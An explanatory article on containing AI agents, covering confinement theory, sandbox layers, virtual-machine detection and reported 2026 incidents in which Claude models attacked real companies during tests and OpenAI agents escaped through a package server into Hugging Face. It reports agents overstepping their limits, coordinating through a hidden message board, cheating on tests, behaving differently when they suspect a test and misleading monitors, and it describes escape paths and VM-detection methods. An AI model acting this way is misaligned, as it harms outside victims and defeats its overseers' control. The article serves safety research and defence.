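Lampson cared mainly about the outputs. The other guarantees are there because researchers need to observe the AI accurately. The slides give the example of an AI that plays Super Mario. Such a program usually runs in an emulator, which imitates a game console. If the AI found a bug in the emulator, it could write a high score directly into memory instead of playing well. No information would leave the computer, but the researchers would overestimate the AI's skill.

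Babcock and colleagues did not think disconnecting the computer from every network was enough. An isolated AI could still falsify its test results, disable its monitors or hide code in the hardware. Even looking at its output can be risky. Terminal programs, which display text on a researcher's screen, treat certain sequences of characters as commands, and some have had bugs that let such text run programs. The Future of Life Institute asked whether an AI could use similar characters to hide parts of its log files.

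Researchers also have to want to use the container, a requirement the Institute's survey calls "uptake". A good container would allow the same experiments as an ordinary computer, work on many kinds of hardware, run almost as fast and offer familiar tools. It might also attract users by making programs easier to inspect, since software spread over many machines is usually hard to debug. A secure but inconvenient container could be less secure in practice, because a researcher might disable an essential protection to get around a limitation.

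Babcock and colleagues therefore described three grades of containment. Light containment uses convenient tools such as virtual machines, software sandboxes and network firewalls. Medium containment adds moderately expensive measures, such as special hardware or a second team that supervises in real time. Heavy containment uses methods that there are strong theoretical reasons to think no AI could get around, such as yes-or-no questions and encrypted computation. They expected researchers in a competitive field to reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind.

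Babcock and colleagues found that critical vulnerabilities had been discovered in the previous two years in every major virtualization and sandboxing product they examined. They recommended combining several different kinds of protection, so that one bug would not defeat them all. Graphics processors made secure confinement harder. A former Nvidia programmer, quoted in Babcock's slides, estimated that the software controlling them contained well over a million lines of code, more than a hundred times as many as the seL4 kernel.

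A confined AI could manipulate its keepers more easily if it had read books on psychology or knew what they cared about. But to teach it human values, researchers would have to give it much of that information. Turchin (2021) combined more than 50 proposed measures into a design based on the layered defenses of nuclear power plants, and concluded that the design might contain an AI of about human ability but not a superintelligence.

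### Running an AI under encryption

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data it can't read, would provide a much stronger box. It could protect an agent from its host, but Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed using it to protect the host from the agent. The operators would encrypt the AI and all its data, run it without decrypting anything, and then decrypt only its answer.

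The host adds and multiplies encrypted numbers in an order that does not depend on the values they encrypt. The AI's computation changes the numbers, but they look random without the key, so the AI can't use them to signal to anyone who lacks it. The table shows which ways of influencing the outside world this encryption would block.

| How the AI might affect the outside | Does the encryption block it? |
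|---|---|
| Varying its memory use, power draw or radio emissions to send a signal or flip bits | Yes |
| Sending the operating system a request that exploits a bug | Yes, because the encrypted program makes no requests |
| Signaling by when it finishes | Yes, if the keepers fix the number of steps in advance |
| Influencing people through the decrypted answer | No |
| Benefiting from a key that leaks from the keepers' own machine | No |
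| Persuading or tempting someone to run an unencrypted copy | Only until someone decrypts an answer, and curiosity alone might tempt them |

One objection is that a superintelligence would break the encryption. Christiano replied that the protection depends on the difficulty of a mathematical problem, so a cleverer AI gains nothing if the problem is too hard. Nobody has proved that the problem is that hard. Encryption also prevents the keepers from seeing what the AI is doing, which conflicts with the need for accurate observations. They could run a monitor under the same encryption and decrypt only its alarm, but this would require still more computation.

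The AI's answer remains the weak point. Christiano suggested asking an untrusted AI to write a safe one. The operators would check the new program under encryption, decrypt one bit to learn whether it had passed, and run it only if it had. This requires an automatic test of whether an AI is safe, which nobody has. Critics argued that approving an AI designed by a hostile superintelligence would take stronger methods of proof than building a safe AI from the start.

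The scheme works better when only one answer can pass the test. If the keepers ask for the two prime factors of 8,051, smaller first, the AI can either answer 83 and 97 or fail the test, so it controls one bit. If 1,024 different answers would pass, its choice among them can carry 10 bits, as many as the bill carries in Lampson's example.

Babcock's slides list homomorphic encryption among the expensive strategies, and it is still far too slow for a large language model. In *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a developer says they began learning the necessary mathematics and programming in September 2023, more than a decade after Christiano's proposal.

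### What developers use in 2026

Developers now commonly use light containment, running AI agents in virtual machines and software sandboxes. They often add a filter that limits which network addresses an agent can contact, as Anthropic does for Claude Cowork. Limits on outgoing data resemble the proposal to restrict an oracle's answers, but companies use them mainly to protect model weights from theft. Safe questions, counterfactual oracles and encrypted boxes remain proposals.

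Many AI systems now have tools and network access, so they no longer fit the oracle model. A chatbot that only writes text is similar to an oracle, but it has millions of readers instead of a few trained keepers. An agent's output includes commands that a computer carries out, often before anyone has read them. Some agents ask a person to approve important steps, which keeps a limited form of the gatekeeper role, but a tired user who clicks "allow" is a much weaker safeguard than the trained staff that Babcock and colleagues had in mind.

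Babcock's slides predicted this compromise, in which developers would run all AGI experiments on networked computers "so developers can get work done", with routers limiting where messages could come from and go. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reported that existing AI either made no attempt to escape or could not break out of simulations. Agents have since broken out of test environments and into real companies' systems. Babcock and colleagues had recommended light containment mainly for groups that did not yet have an AGI and needed to keep one from escaping before they noticed they had built it, but companies now rely on it for products in daily use.

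## Can a confined agent tell what kind of system it is running in?

Lampson's rules limit what flows out of a program but not what flows in. Every command an AI agent runs returns some output, such as file names, error messages, dates or the addresses of other machines. The agent can learn about its surroundings from this output even if the sandbox lets nothing out, and its conclusions may change how it behaves.

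An agent might infer that it is in a sandbox, how the sandbox is built, or whether the situation is a test, and each inference needs different evidence. Odd timing may reveal a virtual machine, and the name of a virtual device may reveal which company's product it is. Knowing the product would help an agent trying to escape, since Babcock and colleagues found recent critical vulnerabilities in every major product they examined. Timing and device names don't reveal whether the task is a test, because companies also run agents in sandboxes for ordinary work. The task itself offers better clues, such as messages from a supposed colleague that read as if a language model wrote them.

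### Virtual machines and real hardware

Security researchers first studied this question in software unrelated to AI. Analysts often run malicious software in a virtual machine to see what it does, but malware writers can program it to detect the virtual machine and do nothing. Some researchers therefore hoped to build a virtual machine that no program could distinguish from a real computer. In 2007, Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues argued in *Compatibility is Not Transparency* that this is practically impossible.

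A virtual machine depends on a hypervisor, a program that shares out the real hardware and imitates the rest. Its makers want ordinary software to run correctly and fast, and most software works even if the hardware looks implausible. VMware's virtual machines, for example, always imitated the same Intel motherboard from the 1990s, even when they reported two AMD processors, which that motherboard could not hold. Their virtual network cards carried identification numbers specific to VMware.

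Other differences arise because the hypervisor shares some resources with the program it runs. Garfinkel and colleagues wrote a program that measured the size of the processor's store of recent address translations twice, the second time while repeatedly performing operations that the hypervisor has to handle. On a virtual machine, the second measurement was smaller because the hypervisor had taken some of the space.

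Timing is the hardest difference to hide. Reading from a device might take a hundred processor cycles on real hardware but only one on a virtual machine, while some memory accesses can take a thousand times longer than normal because the hypervisor intervenes. The hypervisor can falsify the clock, much as Lipner's virtual time would, but a program can measure speed without a clock. It can run two operations side by side, one that the hypervisor must handle and one that runs without its involvement, and compare how many times each one finishes.

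To pass all such comparisons, the hypervisor would have to simulate the whole computer cycle by cycle. Garfinkel and colleagues estimate that this would slow the computer by a factor of about 25,000, so one second of work would take almost seven hours. Keeping the inside clocks consistent with each other would therefore make them fall further behind outside clocks, and any contact with an outside machine would reveal the delay.

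The paper has only one small experiment, and some of its examples are specific to the hypervisors of 2007. But its main argument applies to any program that can run code of its choice and measure the results, as most coding agents can. Garfinkel and colleagues nevertheless expected detection to matter less over time, because malicious software that avoided virtual machines would soon miss too many valuable targets. Similarly, detecting a virtual machine is only weak evidence that an agent is in a test if most real tasks also run in virtual machines. Suppose an agent initially puts the chance that it is in a test at 10 percent, and that all tests and 80 percent of real tasks run in virtual machines. Detecting a virtual machine raises its estimate only to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 12 percent.

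### Four incidents at Anthropic

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which agents had the harder task of telling whether the network they could reach was real. Anthropic had searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI reported that some OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) described three cases in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth and reported that a scan of about 481 million transcripts had found no others of similar severity.

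All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by a contractor called Irregular, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. None of the prompts listed which machines the model was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

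The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the task impossible. It tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it tried seven more times during the run. It also explored the network and got into a third party's machine, where it found a password that gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information before it ran out of tokens. It raised the possibility that the machines belonged to someone outside the exercise in only 1 percent of its reasoning passages.

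Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat service. In four runs, it failed to find the name on the intended target, came across a real company with almost the same name, and attacked that company instead. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account. This model did not mistake the company for a simulation. When researchers later replayed the transcript and interrupted it with questions, the model said the company was real 89 percent of the time and said it had permission 75 percent of the time. When they asked who had given permission, it always admitted that it had none.

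Anthropic is most concerned about the incident with Claude Mythos 5. A document in the exercise had instructions for employees to install a package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for its target to install it. It needed an email address to register, and it spent much of the run looking for a phone number, and for money to buy one, before it found a free email service that PyPI accepted. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of the systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

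Early in the run, the model wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack on the real world and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the site was not real. It did not recognize the authorities that certified the websites' identities, and it took the machines' 2026 date as a sign that somebody had staged the environment.

In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model lost its target because the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model wrote about 50,000 tokens on whether the internet it could reach was real, testing as it went, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It mistook neighboring machines for other contestants' targets, broke into one company's systems, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. Later it recognized that the company was real, declared it out of bounds and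 stopped.

### How the models treated the evidence

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the attempt to make models behave as they should). It revised that judgment in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

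To measure the bias, researchers showed separate copies of each model the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the run. Copies of Mythos 5 judged that 79 percent of the outputs came from real systems, while the model in the original run had recognized only about 1 percent as real. For the research model's period of deliberation, the figures were 66 and 31 percent. These comparisons may overstate the bias, because the original models' prompt falsely stated that they had no internet access, which gave them some reason to discount what they saw.

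A second experiment tested whether the evidence affected what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic restarted the run just before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the network was real. With these signs, the model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent either way. Only an unambiguous message that the host was on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated route in 22 percent of replays.

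The research model's decision to stop may have been lucky. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because much of their training takes place in one. That assumption is usually right in training, but it is a poor basis for an attack. In one replay, Mythos 5 estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate when asked why it was going ahead. Even if 5 percent had been correct, one in twenty such attacks would have hit a real victim.

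The bias can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 percent when it could not.

Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned and serious, but not a new kind of misalignment. It found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. It also concluded that it had made a mistake in training Mythos 5 by leaving out exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. METR, an independent AI evaluator, agreed to investigate. In the safety report for its next models, called a system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

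### Suspicion of being tested

Developers now try to measure how often models suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model commented on being tested about 30 percent more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently. Because a model can suspect a test without writing that down, Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, and found signs in about 29 percent of transcripts that it was considering whether it was being tested.

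The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses a stricter measure, the share of transcripts in which internal signs of suspicion appear to have shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives that share as 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs, from the institute's pre-release tests of models, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

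Anthropic allows its models to notice tests but asks them to behave as if the consequences may be real. If they did, suspecting a test would be harmless. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, suspicion changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, so readers can't tell how far to trust the other results.

One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and used a single environment for this comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative.

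Suppose a model cheats at the rates measured for Fable 5.2, which are 7 percent when it recognizes a test and 34 percent when it doesn't. If it recognizes 80 percent of its developer's tests, the developer would find cheating in about 12 percent of test runs (0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 34), but the model would cheat in 34 percent of similar real tasks.

Suspecting that a situation is fake can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic ran several models in a simulated version of the capture-the-flag incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. In every run with such an action, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. The simulation can't show what the models would have done with real victims. Because a model may cheat less when it expects someone to grade its honesty but do more damage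 when it thinks its victims are imaginary, a developer can't correct test results by assuming that models always behave better in tests.

### Realistic tests and plain instructions

Making tests more realistic is one way to get more trustworthy results. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) recommends realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. Garfinkel and colleagues' argument suggests that nobody can remove every difference, but AI testers have an easier job than people trying to hide a virtual machine. They need to imitate the systems agents ordinarily work on, and many of those are virtual machines too.

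Making tests more realistic also carries risks. A model that has seen many convincing fake companies has more reason to mistake a real company for a fake. Real internet access makes a test more realistic but exposes outsiders to harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in a separate test, the UK institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online.

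Another way is to tell the agent plainly what kind of system it is running in and what it may do. Anthropic's replays of the incidents provide some evidence for this.

| Model | What Anthropic added to the replay | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Acted against the real company 69 percent of the time |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Acted against it 67 percent of the time |
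| Opus 4.7 | A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted | Acted against it 23 percent of the time, almost always only by reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Never acted against it |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which machines were in bounds, just before its next action | Stopped 90 percent of the time |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped 40 percent of the time |
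| Research model | Permission to end an impossible task without penalty | Always gave up within four turns of losing its target |

For Opus 4.7, clearer rules worked much better than more evidence that the company was real. Anthropic suggested in July that the models would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompts had explained which systems were in bounds. The results for Mythos 5 make that less certain, because a reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns, and the runs Anthropic was discussing lasted hundreds or thousands of actions. A developer might have to repeat the rules throughout a run, and would still need a sandbox that enforces them.

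Clear instructions must also be accurate. The original prompts said there was no internet access, which helped mislead the models. An operator who isn't certain that a network is sealed would do better to tell the agent to treat any system not on a list as real and forbidden.

Testers can tell an agent the rules without telling it that it is in a test. Fable 5.2's results suggest that disclosing the test can change the behavior testers want to measure. A list of permitted machines is just as appropriate in real work, so it doesn't reveal the test. Testers can therefore combine realistic surroundings with honest rules, but they will also need some tests with vague rules, because real users often give vague instructions.

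To find out how much each policy helps, researchers would have to vary them separately. They could run the same tasks from the beginning, with and without a list of permitted machines, and with signs that suggest a test, real work or neither. If the signs did not change how often a model broke the rules, making the tests more realistic would add little, no matter how often the model said it suspected a test. If the list reduced violations only when the model suspected a test, it would give little protection in real use.

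Researchers would also need to know how often agents break rules in ordinary work, since realistic tests are meant to predict that rate. Serious violations may be so rare that even a large sample contains none. If 3,000 real tasks passed without one, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

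## How well have sandboxes held AI agents?

Clear instructions made Anthropic's agents break fewer rules, but an instruction can't stop an agent that misreads or ignores it. Developers rely on sandboxes to contain such agents. In 2026, some sandboxes held, some were left with an opening, and agents broke out of one by finding previously unknown flaws.

### The layers of a sandbox

Developers usually combine several kinds of limit. The table lists the common ones, with approximate startup times from *Sandlock*. Startup time matters because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute.

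| Layer | What it does | What it still depends on | Startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The kernel refuses requests for forbidden files, network ports or operations | The host's kernel | 6 to 30 milliseconds |
| Container | Gives a program its own view of files, processes and network | The host's kernel | 300 milliseconds (Docker) |
| Container with a second kernel | Handles most of the program's requests in an ordinary program that imitates a kernel | The imitation kernel | 200 milliseconds (gVisor) |
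| Virtual machine | Gives a program a real kernel of its own on simulated hardware | The hypervisor | 100 milliseconds (Firecracker) |
| Network rules | Let traffic go only to approved addresses | The filter, and every service at those addresses | None |
| Credentials kept outside | Leave passwords and keys where the agent can't read them | The program that holds them | None |

A program under process limits or in an ordinary container still sends its requests to the same kernel as everything else on the machine. One serious error in that kernel can defeat either protection. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, compared with the 8,830 lines of C covered by the seL4 proof. *Sandlock* relies on process limits and explicitly excludes kernel flaws and side channels from the threats it addresses.

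Network rules can contain an agent that has already broken another layer, because the agent still needs a way to send data out. Keeping credentials outside the sandbox is cruder but very reliable, because an agent can't leak a password that was never in the sandbox, even if it is persuaded to try.

### How Anthropic contains Claude

Anthropic uses a different combination for each of three products, depending on how well the typical user can supervise the agent. Its chat service runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container that lasts for one session. The agent can't access the user's computer, which limits both the damage and the work it can do there.

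Claude Code, a tool for programmers, runs on the user's machine. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93 percent of these requests, and paid less attention the more of them they saw. Anthropic then added process limits that let the agent write inside the project folder and blocked network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84 percent. Anthropic also built "auto mode", in which a second model checks commands in place of the user. That model blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands and misses about 17 percent of overeager ones, so Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox rather than as a replacement for one.

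Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge code. It runs commands in a virtual machine that can access only the folder the user has chosen, and the user's credentials stay outside. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and any fault during startup made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the part that talks to the model outside and kept code execution inside. The isolation also prevented companies' security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to rely on logs they can collect afterward.

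Several of Anthropic's defenses failed. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project's settings take effect before the user had agreed to trust the project. Claude Code now reads those settings only after the user agrees. In a February 2026 security exercise, a colleague tricked an employee into pasting in a prompt that told Claude to send out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The defenses trained into the model are designed to catch instructions that don't come from the user, so they didn't stop a prompt the user had pasted in. Only blocking Claude's access to the network or to the credentials file would have helped.

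In the Cowork leak described earlier, a network filter that Anthropic had written itself failed to stop files from leaving through an approved address. Anthropic concluded that standard components such as hypervisors and gVisor had held in all its products, and that the failures were in what it had built around them.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a much larger failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a separate technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization.

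The agents worked in separate sandboxes, most of them with no internet access and no permitted way to contact one another. They needed to install software, so OpenAI let them reach Artifactory, a package server it ran internally. The server could connect to the internet to fetch packages. Many sandboxes used the same password for it.

The trouble began in training, where OpenAI had unintentionally made some tasks impossible. One agent needed a file it had no way to download. On May 12, it left a note on the package server asking whether any other agent had the file. It could do this with the shared password, without exploiting a flaw. Other agents found and answered notes like this one, using the server as a message board.

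| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the package server | Around this time, one team saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the server | Traced an alert to the tests and the message board, and let the tests continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Rebuilt it, removed the shared password and resumed the tests |
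| July 8 | Found another way to the internet and set up a new message board | Did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 19–21 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Answered an alert, stopped the tests, found the link to Hugging Face and announced it |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 servers and took full control of at least one machine. They gained administrator access to a cluster and obtained four private code repositories, a limited amount of private data, and credentials for cloud accounts and the company's messaging system. They also searched the company's internal messages for information about their own test, according to *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

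The agents were looking for answers to a test called ExploitGym, which gives an agent a piece of software with a flaw and asks it to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden text. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Most of the agents had already worked out the hidden text by cheating, but they kept going because they had read online that the grader also checked how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

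Some of the agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and left without taking part. One noted that an attack on Hugging Face was outside its instructions and paused, but carried on when another agent posted "GO".

### When staff noticed, and what they changed

OpenAI stopped the tests 54 days after an agent first reached the internet through the package server. The response failed as well as the sandbox. On June 27, the on-call staff knew that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other machines, but advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. That may well be true, in which case the on-call staff's findings did not reach the people who needed them.

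Outside observers were harsher. Green notes that OpenAI had also left a publicly known flaw in its Linux kernel unpatched for weeks. In *What Happened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls letting the models carry on after the rebuild an "utterly insane move". Willison, who reconstructed the events from a talk OpenAI gave, stresses how quickly the agents moved because each shared its techniques and passwords with the rest. A rare success, which would help only one agent in an ordinary sandbox test, therefore helped all of them.

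OpenAI removed the package server from the research sandboxes. High-risk code now has to run in virtual machines, behind two separate sets of network controls that the code can't alter. A model reads the agents' written reasoning during training and tests and alerts staff to suspicious behavior. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company also paused some of its training, and "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model mainly responsible, as Fortune (2026) reported.

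OpenAI calculates that the new monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they entered Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company tuned its monitors on the same incident. Monitoring also depends on people believing the alerts. Alderson, who argues that detection is not containment, quotes Anthropic's admission that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct alerts as false positives, and OpenAI's June alert was also correct.

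The agents also lacked the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's models in its products. In preliminary tests, adding these cut attacks on systems outside the task to less than a hundredth of the previous rate. OpenAI had left them out, along with its filters against hacking, to measure the most the models could do. A company that tests for dangerous abilities this way is running its least restrained agents, so it needs a stronger sandbox for tests than for its products.

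### The ways out, in Lampson's terms

Lampson's classes fit most of these paths, although he was thinking of a single program with a dishonest author.

| Path | Lampson's class |
|---|---|
| Notes in files on the package server | Storage channel |
| Notes in the names of folders, after the rebuild | Storage channel |
| Requests that the package server passed on to the internet | Legitimate channel, since the agents were allowed to request packages |
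| Results left in public datasets for other agents to collect | Storage channel |
| Control of the machines beneath the sandbox | None, because the supervisor itself had failed |
| Other people's passwords, found on the internet | None, because access control had failed |

The folder names closely resemble Lampson's file lock. After the rebuild, the agents could no longer leave notes as they had before, but they could still create folders, and the system also stores folder names.

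The package server broke Lampson's transitivity rule, under which a confined program may call only programs that are trusted or also confined. OpenAI treated the server as trusted, but it had flaws that neither OpenAI nor the server's maker knew about. Because the server had its own internet connection, an agent could exploit those flaws to get out. On July 9, an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls stopped it. The agent then got out through the package server, which the firewall had an exception for.

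Lampson also required confined programs to keep no memory between calls. The message board gave the agents such a memory. Rebuilding the server erased the notes but did not reset the trained model or the shared storage. OpenAI had trained the main model while the board existed, and that model's agents built a new board within two days. On July 19, agents using a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in the server's storage and used them to regain administrator access.

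OpenAI reported no use of a covert channel in Lampson's sense. Agents that can leave each other written notes have no reason to signal through processor speed, and staff who missed the notes would probably have missed the signals too. Lampson's standard example of a covert channel is the load a program puts on a machine, and load did reveal that something was wrong. The agents used the package server so heavily that it crashed, which alerted the people responsible for it.

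### Siren

The OpenAI agents had to find the flaws in their sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests what an agent does when a flaw is easy to find. Siren gives a model a routine task in a sandbox that the researchers have deliberately weakened, and puts something useful outside it.

According to the Chinese news site DoNews (杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*), Siren has 26 weakened sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a file, a password or a simulated internet service. The task may be urgent or involve a search, but it does not instruct or permit the model to leave the sandbox. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the weak one to protect real systems. The models run without the safeguards of Anthropic's products.

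Anthropic separately measures whether a model tries to reach outside its sandbox, whether it uses what it finds there, and whether it does so without any reasonable claim to permission. The newest models, the Claude 5.5 series and Claude Mythos 5.2, reached or tried to reach outside in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios, but went on to unauthorized use in only 0.6 to 1.6 percent. The rate of unauthorized use was 25.8 percent for Mythos 5 and 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic does not fully know why the newer models do better, but it thinks training on limits and permissions may have helped.

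Whether the first figure is alarming depends on what the agent was doing. A model that tests a boundary while looking for a missing file may be troubleshooting as a careful engineer would. But a sandbox is meant to work regardless of the agent's judgment, and in a fifth to a third of these scenarios the outcome depended entirely on that judgment.

Anthropic told the models what kind of sandbox they were in and what was off limits, and instructed them to stop and report if they lacked permission. This cut reaching outside the sandbox by 68 to 96 percent, depending on the model, and lowered the rate for the newest models to about 2 percent or less. When Anthropic also added auto mode and a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox, unauthorized use fell to zero for five models and 0.1 percent for Mythos 5. If each model was tested once on each scenario, zero in 1,700 is still consistent with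 a true rate of about 1 in 570.

Anthropic warned that these percentages don't predict how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. The scenarios are unusually tempting, so the real rate could be far lower. It could also be higher, because the newer models may have held back when they suspected a test. *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026) attributes this caution to Anthropic. In the small experiment described earlier, telling Claude Fable 5.2 that a task was a benchmark cut its cheating almost fivefold. If suspicion had an equally strong effect in Siren, and every model was suspicious, a measured rate of 1.6 percent would correspond to almost 8 percent among unsuspecting models.

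### Bad configuration or too much to attack?

People who have studied these failures disagree about what they show. One view is that they were familiar mistakes that competent engineers prevent. Anthropic took this position in July about the three test incidents it had found by then. InfoQ (2026) reported that the company blamed, among other things, a lack of filtering on outgoing traffic, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces the internet access to a misconfiguration. No agent had to break a sandbox to get out. Anthropic later also blamed the models' recklessness, but that concerns what they did once they were outside.

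Much of OpenAI's experience fits this view too. A careful engineer would not have given thousands of untrusted programs one password to a shared server with its own internet connection, left a known kernel flaw unpatched, or restarted the tests before understanding what had happened.

Others argue that ordinary software has too many flaws to confine an agent that is good at finding them. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which tried to confine OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber in a standard virtual machine. The model got out so often that the tester concluded such a machine has "simply too much attack surface", meaning too many parts that an attacker can probe. Even a simulated display gives an attacker more to probe. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* makes the same argument about containers, which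 share the host's kernel and therefore its flaws.

If configuration is the problem, escapes should trace back to wrong settings, homemade parts and missing patches, and should become rare at careful companies. If the software itself is the problem, agents should keep finding unknown flaws in standard products, they should find another way out when one is closed, and more capable models should escape more often from the same sandbox.

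So far, each has been partly right. Anthropic's product failures were in its own code, and its test incidents came from a wrong setting. But Artifactory is a standard product, and OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in it. When OpenAI closed their first route to the internet, the agents found another in two days. In October, the security company AIR reported a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a widely used commercial product (Smalley 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). Cowork's network filter had also failed, but Vercel's customers had bought theirs ready-made.

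An incident in September could support either side. According to Green, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after catching an agent using DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach a remote chatbot. The agent did this after the company had tightened its network controls, which suggests that agents keep finding gaps. But attackers have smuggled data through DNS lookups for decades, blocking that route is standard advice, and staff caught the agent this time.

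The pessimists have a stronger case because agents make so many attempts. If an agent escaped a well-configured sandbox only once in 10,000 runs, about 14 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic first searched would have ended in an escape. Sandboxes engineered well enough for occasional human attackers may be inadequate for agents that try to escape on every hard task.

*Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, introduces a benchmark of whether agents can break out of containers. It measures ability, whereas Siren leaves a way out to measure whether agents are willing to take it. The most informative test would run successive models against one fully patched sandbox with no connection to any shared service. If escapes stayed near zero as the models improved, that would mean most past failures were avoidable, while a rise would mean that careful configuration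 only delays escapes.

Both diagnoses have led to similar repairs. Anthropic paused the tests it ran with outside contractors, and Collab365's *Anthropic makes agent evaluations stop on sandbox escape* reports that the company now uses sandboxes with no internet access, checks them for ways out before each run, and monitors the agent as it works. OpenAI's removal of the package server follows the same logic, since an agent can't exploit flaws in a service it can't reach. This is a step back toward Lampson's total isolation, and it has the drawback he described. An agent that can't install software or look anything up can't do much of the work people want from it.

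## Can an agent read secrets and outside text without leaking the secrets?

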